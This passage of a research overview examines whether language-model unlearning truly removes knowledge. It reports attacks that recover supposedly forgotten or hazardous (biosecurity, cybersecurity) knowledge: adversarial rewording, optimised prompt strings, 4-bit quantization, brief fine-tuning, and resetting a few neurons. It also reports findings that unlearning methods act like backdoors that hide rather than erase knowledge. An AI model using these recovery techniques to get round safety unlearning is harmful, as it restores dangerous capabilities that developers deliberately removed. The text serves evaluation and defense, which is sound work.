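A developer who chooses settings by looking at the final test is partly fitting them to that test. Both competitions guarded against this. In the NeurIPS competition, teams saw a public leaderboard while they worked, but the organisers awarded prizes based on results from a new random division of the data into forget and retain sets. They also kept the details of their attacks secret so that teams couldn't design methods around them. SemEval used hidden documents for the same purpose. ZJUKLAB's membership score fell from 0.997 in its own test to 0.048 on the hidden documents, which shows how much a team's own test can overstate a result. AILS-NTUA's score fell much less, from about 0.75 on the released documents to 0.706.

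Triantafillou and colleagues set a harder test by moving the NeurIPS entries from faces to a new dataset, FEMNIST, which contains handwritten digits and letters in 62 classes. To make the move as easy as they could, they kept the same type of network and the same number of images, and the forget set was again all the images from certain people. They first ran the methods with their old settings, then tuned them lightly by trying three values for each of three settings.

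The organisers found no good setting for Fanchuan, the competition's winner, among the 27 combinations. They varied only the learning rates of its three phases, so other changes, such as fewer rounds, might have worked. Seif needed a change to run properly because its weighting of the age groups assumed ten classes. Sebastian was by far the best method with its old settings and remained one of the strongest after tuning, which the organisers tentatively attribute to its simplicity. An older method, which trains on random labels and then repairs the model, beat some of the top entries after the same light tuning.

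## Testing whether the forgetting lasts

The tests so far evaluate a model immediately after unlearning. Once the model is released, people reword the questions, compress the weights and train it further, and each of these can bring back knowledge that seemed to be gone.

### Why hiding is cheaper than erasing

A combined objective scores the model's outputs (or, with RMU, its activations at one layer). If one change to the weights erases a fact and another only stops the model from using it, the two can get the same forgetting score. The preserving terms then favour whichever change disturbs the kept data less. For a small change Δ in the weights, the KL penalty is approximately

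KL penalty ≈ ½ × Σᵢ Σⱼ Fᵢⱼ × Δᵢ × Δⱼ

The matrix F, called the Fisher information, reflects how strongly each weight affects predictions on the kept data. The penalty is therefore a squared distance from the original weights, in which some weights count more than others. Suppose that erasing a fact means changing a weight that many other answers depend on (F = 4) by 0.5, while hiding it means changing a weight that matters almost only for forget-set text (F = 0.1) by the same amount. The penalties are

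½ × 4 × 0.5² = 0.5

½ × 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.0125

Hiding knowledge takes a fortieth of the effort of removing it. Low learning rates and early stopping also keep the unlearned model close to the original. This explains how a model can score well on both forgetting and utility while retaining the knowledge, though it doesn't prove that any particular model is hiding it.

### Changing the question

The easiest check is to ask for the same facts in different ways. Gupta and colleagues tested versions of Llama 3.2 3B that had been made to forget 1 percent of the authors in TOFU, each using one of four methods. A second language model rewrote TOFU's questions as eight kinds of attack, including role-play, claims of authority and passages to complete. When an attempt failed, the attacking model revised it and tried again. It had never trained on TOFU, so it could not include the answers in its prompts.

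A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1 by how much of the true answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak. Each method had to answer 40 questions under all eight attacks, for a total of 320 replies:

| Method | Forget quality | Leaks, all attacks (%) | Claims of authority (%) | Multiple choice (%) | Completion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8 | 82.5 | 47.5 | 72.5 |
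| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7 | 82.5 | 50.0 | 77.5 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3 | 90.0 | 45.0 | 75.0 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3 | 87.5 | 70.0 | 95.0 |

The original model leaked in 87.5 percent of its replies, so by this measure even the best method lowered the rate by less than 15 percentage points. Some of the leaks are certainly real, because a model could hardly produce those answers without having been trained on them. For example, the AltPO model stated that one invented author had won the Prix Goncourt, and the NPO model repeated word for word a sentence about how another author's parents had influenced his style.

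The rates are probably too high, though. One of the researchers checked ten replies without seeing the judge's scores and agreed with the automatic decision in seven. Two of the disagreements were wrong answers that counted as leaks. In one, the model described an author's parents as an architect and a journalist when the correct answer was a florist and a game developer, and the judge gave it 0.739. A higher threshold would not have fixed that. The third disagreement was a correct answer that scored 0.190 and fell just short of counting as a leak. The team picked the ten replies to cover different methods and attacks, so three in ten is not an estimate of the judge's error rate.

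More importantly, Gupta and colleagues give no leak rate for the retrained reference, although they needed that model to calculate forget quality. Their main example of a leak is the SimNPO model's correct statement that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which any model could guess from his name. If the retrained reference also leaked in 60 percent of its replies, a rate of 73 percent would be much less alarming. Some evidence suggests that guessing doesn't explain all the leaks. If they came mostly from guessable answers, the same questions should produce leaks under every method, but the correlations between the methods' leakage scores were weak, from −0.02 to 0.29.

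Translating the questions is another test, because forgetting in one language does not always carry over to others. Gupta and colleagues translated their 40 questions into seven languages and counted only 33 leaks in 1,116 replies, or about 3 percent. The questions had no adversarial framing, and a leak now meant a ROUGE score above 0.3, so this rate isn't comparable with the earlier 73 to 84 percent. The rate was 10 percent in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. If the models replied in the language of the question and the reference answers were in English, ROUGE would have missed most leaks in non-Latin scripts.

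Results also vary between tasks. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) tested eight methods on WMDP with three families of models. RMU and TAR, which was designed to resist tampering, resisted the attacks well, while ELM leaked after prompt changes as simple as adding irrelevant text in another language. On TOFU, RMU had the highest leak rate and the lowest forget quality of the four methods tested there, so it may have forgotten less to begin with.

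An evaluator should also ask the same question many times, because a test that looks only at the model's most likely reply misses answers that appear occasionally. If each reply reveals the answer with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent replies is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an unlearned model still gives the answer in 2 percent of its replies, there is an 87 percent chance that the answer will appear at least once in 100 tries. But for a model that was never trained on the answer and gives it by chance in 0.5 percent of its replies, the probability is still 39 percent. The evaluator should therefore compare how often the unlearned model and the retrained reference give the answer, rather than only checking whether it ever appears.

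### Compressing the weights

Many people run language models at lower precision to save memory. A 4-bit format allows only 16 values for each weight within a block, so every weight rounds to the nearest one. If these values are 0.02 apart, a weight of 0.113 becomes 0.12, and if unlearning changed that weight to 0.117, it also becomes 0.12 and the change disappears. At this spacing, if unlearning moves weights by 0.004 on average and they lie at random between the permitted values, about four in five round to the same value they would have had without unlearning.

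The undated forum post *reversing unlearning with compression techniques* describes a 2024 experiment on MUSE by Zhang and colleagues (a different Zhang from the one behind NPO), in which 4-bit rounding restored a substantial part of the forgotten knowledge in Llama 2 7B. The post replicates this on TOFU with Llama 3.1 8B, though its data may not be the standard version, because it describes TOFU as having 450 authors and the published dataset has 200. It also examines pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero, and includes a retrained reference model, so it can separate recovered knowledge from the ordinary effects of compression. A developer who releases a 4-bit copy of a model therefore can't rely on tests run at full precision.

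The rounding problem puts the developer in a bind. Larger weight changes survive compression better, but they also do more damage to utility.

### Training the model further

*Relearning* tests train the unlearned model a little more and measure how much of the forgotten knowledge returns. Someone who downloads a model's weights can do the same training, and a customer who fine-tunes a model for an unrelated job may bring the knowledge back by accident.

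*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Łucki and others in which RMU reduced a model's accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions from 64.4 to 29.9 percent. After training on just five examples from the retain set, the model scored 62.4 percent. The increase corresponds to about 400 questions. Five harmless texts can hardly teach that many answers, so the knowledge was probably still in the model.

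According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), Deeb and Roger (2024) fine-tuned unlearned models on some facts from the forget set, then tested them on others that could not be inferred from the first group. This guards against simply teaching the models the answers. Accuracy on the second group returned to 88 percent of its level before unlearning.

### Looking inside the model

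The most direct evidence on whether unlearning hides knowledge or removes it comes from the model's internals. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined neurons in publicly released models that had undergone unlearning on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. Here, a neuron is a unit that adds a fixed vector to the signal passing through the model, scaled by how strongly it fires. They conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

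In the standard test, the model chooses among the letters A to D, and many of the models scored close to guessing. Shone and Dunlap also compared the probabilities the model gave to the text of each answer. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports that 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly, well above the 25 percent expected from guessing. The proper baseline is probably somewhat higher than 25 percent, since the right answer is sometimes just the most plausible sentence, even to a model never trained on cybersecurity text. The test also doesn't measure whether any of these models could help someone carry out an attack.

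The methods hid knowledge in two ways. Those with the best scores on the standard test, apparently the ones that act on the model's representations as RMU does, worked like a *backdoor*, a hidden response to a particular trigger, in this case cybersecurity text. After unlearning, certain neurons fired 20 to 100 times as strongly on such text but stayed weak on everything else, and the noise they added disrupted how the model computed its answer. This also fits the RMU model that stopped working properly whenever the word "Challenger" appeared.

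With gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, the model seemed to compute the right answer in its middle layers and then suppress it near the final layer. According to 凤凰网, training had amplified neurons that were already active on all kinds of text, by a factor of 3 to 50 for most of these methods and several hundred for TAR. This also damaged the model's handling of ordinary text, which helps to explain why these methods tend to lose more utility than RMU.

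Shone and Dunlap then tried to undo the hiding. In some of the models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their original state restored many of the lost answers, while resetting randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. This method puts part of the original model back, but a few dozen neurons are unlikely to hold the answers to hundreds of questions. A second experiment, on two methods called K-FADE and CUT, put nothing back. The researchers removed from the activations the single direction along which unlearning had shifted them on cybersecurity text. The share of questions for which the right answer ranked first rose from 32–47 percent to 72–84 percent. Removing a direction should not add facts to a model, so this is the strongest evidence that the knowledge had stayed in the weights.

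Other work supports part of this account. *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow*, an undated forum post, finds that RMU fills the model's internal activations with junk, but that some knowledge stays inaccessible even after the junk is removed. RMU may therefore do some damage that is harder to reverse. *Erase or Hide?* reports that widely used methods create new neurons that mainly suppress the target answer, which resembles the late suppression in NPO and gradient ascent.

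### When the test supplies the knowledge

Feng and colleagues dispute how much recovery tests can prove. Their first objection is that a test may teach the model the knowledge it is meant to detect. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's authors, ten for each, and trained Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU, so it had no knowledge of the authors to recover, yet its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly. Each author was invented separately, so the model must have learned patterns in how the questions and answers were written. An evaluator who saw the same rise in an unlearned model could easily mistake it for recovered knowledge.

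Prompts can carry information too. In one kind of attack, an algorithm searches for a string of 100 tokens that makes the unlearned model answer correctly when the string comes before each question. Feng and colleagues compare the size of such a string with the size of the answers it would need to contain, for about 1,300 four-choice questions and an accuracy of 55 percent:

answers: 1,300 × log₂ 4 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

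string: 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

The string has room for the answers but doesn't necessarily contain them. The algorithm tuned it on fewer than ten questions, so it had little chance to pick up the other answers except from a model that had learned them. To test this, Feng and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 3.2 1B to memorise the biosecurity test, used it to find a string, and gave the string to the ordinary model. The ordinary model's accuracy rose from 39.9 to 53.8 percent. The string may have carried answers from the memorising copy, or it may have helped the ordinary model use what it had already learned. Either way, a prompt raised the score of a model that had never undergone unlearning, so a similar rise after unlearning is ambiguous.

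Their second objection is that the result depends on the format of the test. With an optimised string, an unlearned model chose the right letter for 53.9 percent of the biosecurity questions, but wrote the right answer for only 26.3 percent. Further training also restored letter accuracy much better than the ranking of the answer texts, especially for NPO. Shone and Dunlap's models showed the reverse, with knowledge appearing in the answer texts but not in the letters. Neither format is reliably stricter, so evaluators should report both, along with free-text replies.

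Feng and colleagues recommend this kind of reporting across formats and a declared limit on how much information a test may add. They also recommend a test of memorisation based on compression:

compression ratio = tokens in the text / tokens in the shortest prompt that produces it

If a 12-token prompt makes the model output a 60-token passage word for word, the ratio of passage length to prompt length is 5. The prompt is too short to contain the passage, so most of the passage must come from the model. A high ratio is good evidence that unlearning failed, but a low ratio is only weak evidence that it succeeded, because a model can retain a fact without reproducing any particular text.

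The most useful safeguard is to run the same test on a reference model retrained without the knowledge. Suppose further training raises the unlearned model's accuracy from 30 to 60 percent and the reference model's from 30 to 45. The reference model's 15-point gain comes from the further training itself, so only the other 15 points of the unlearned model's gain are evidence of hidden knowledge. Without the reference, all 30 points would look like failed unlearning.

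For hazardous knowledge, a comparable model without the knowledge seldom exists. *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* tests six versions of Llama 3 8B unlearned on biosecurity text, and gives the original Llama the same unrelated training as the unlearned models. This shows whether the training changes scores even without unlearning, but not what a model without the knowledge would have learned from it. Another option is to teach one copy of the original model some invented facts and include them in the forget set. A second copy that is never taught those facts serves as the reference.

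Feng and colleagues' objections weaken the evidence from Gupta and colleagues, who report no such control. The objections matter less for the model that recovered after training on five harmless texts, or for the answers that returned when Shone and Dunlap removed one direction. Those interventions added too little information to explain the recovery.

### Objectives that resist relearning

One response is to include relearning in the objective. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* (2025) describes several methods that simulate an attacker during unlearning. In the simplest version, w is the current weights and the simulated attacker takes one ordinary training step on the forget set:

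w′ = w − η × gradient of the forget-set loss at w

total loss = −a × forget-set loss at w′ + b × retain-set loss at w

The forgetting term now depends on how the model would perform after the attack, so a model that relearns easily gets a poor score. Real attackers take many more steps, and simulating each one takes more computation. The developer also has to guess which data and learning rates attackers will use. TAR is one of these methods. It resisted reworded prompts, but Shone and Dunlap still found signs of late suppression in TAR models. In 2025, the same overview stated that fine-tuning, jailbreaks or a few examples in the prompt could easily reverse all existing unlearning techniques. The results for RMU and TAR under reworded prompts suggest that this claim is slightly too strong, but it agrees with most of the evidence from further training.

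*Layered unlearning* tries to contain the damage from relearning. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) divides the forget set into k parts and works in k stages. With three parts:

| Stage | Parts to unlearn | Parts to retain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B, C |
| 2 | A, B | C |
| 3 | A, B, C | none |

In the first stage, the model has to suppress A while still performing well on B and C, so it cannot rely on a single mechanism that blocks all three. Each later stage should add its own mechanism, so that an attacker who retrains the model on one part will hopefully not recover the others automatically. Unlearning mostly suppresses knowledge, and this approach is meant to make the suppression harder to remove all at once. An attacker with examples from every part could presumably still undo it.

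*Erase or Hide?* targets suppression directly. Its method, Ssiuu, estimates how much each neuron contributes to the target answer and penalizes new negative contributions, so that training instead weakens the neurons that support the answer. UNDO is less targeted and adds noise to the weights before distillation.

### Keeping the knowledge out, or in a separate part

A developer who knows in advance what a model should not learn can filter it out of the training data. The resulting model is close to a retrained reference and has no hidden knowledge of the filtered material to recover. Models whose developers filtered out text on dual-use biology have withstood 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, without any loss of general ability.

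*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens from the pretraining data instead of whole documents, so a mostly harmless page can stay. It uses a model's internal features to label examples with little effort, then trains small classifiers on those labels. Running the classifiers takes a small fraction of the compute used for pretraining. Their mistakes make filtering less effective, but a developer can lower the threshold to catch more dangerous tokens, though this also removes more harmless ones. With enough pretraining compute, filtering was highly effective even with poor classifiers. Because the model learns everything else in the normal way, filtering avoids unlearning's reliance on a retain set that may be incomplete.

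However, filtering removes the knowledge for everyone, including vaccine researchers and security teams with good reasons to use it. Anthropic's GRAM method, which was not in production use when the company published it, is meant to avoid this by using removable modules. The developer can remove a module for most users and keep it for those it trusts. Infobae reports that Shone and Dunlap also suggest separating dangerous information during training, because a model may never be able to fully forget related knowledge that was not on the list of data to remove. The rest of the model may also have learned about the topic, so a model with a module removed would need the same recovery tests as an unlearned model.

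Both approaches require deciding what to exclude before training begins. That is realistic for virology or hacking, where the categories are known years ahead, but it doesn't help a person who asks a company to delete their records from an existing model. Neither approach stops a model from using dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt.
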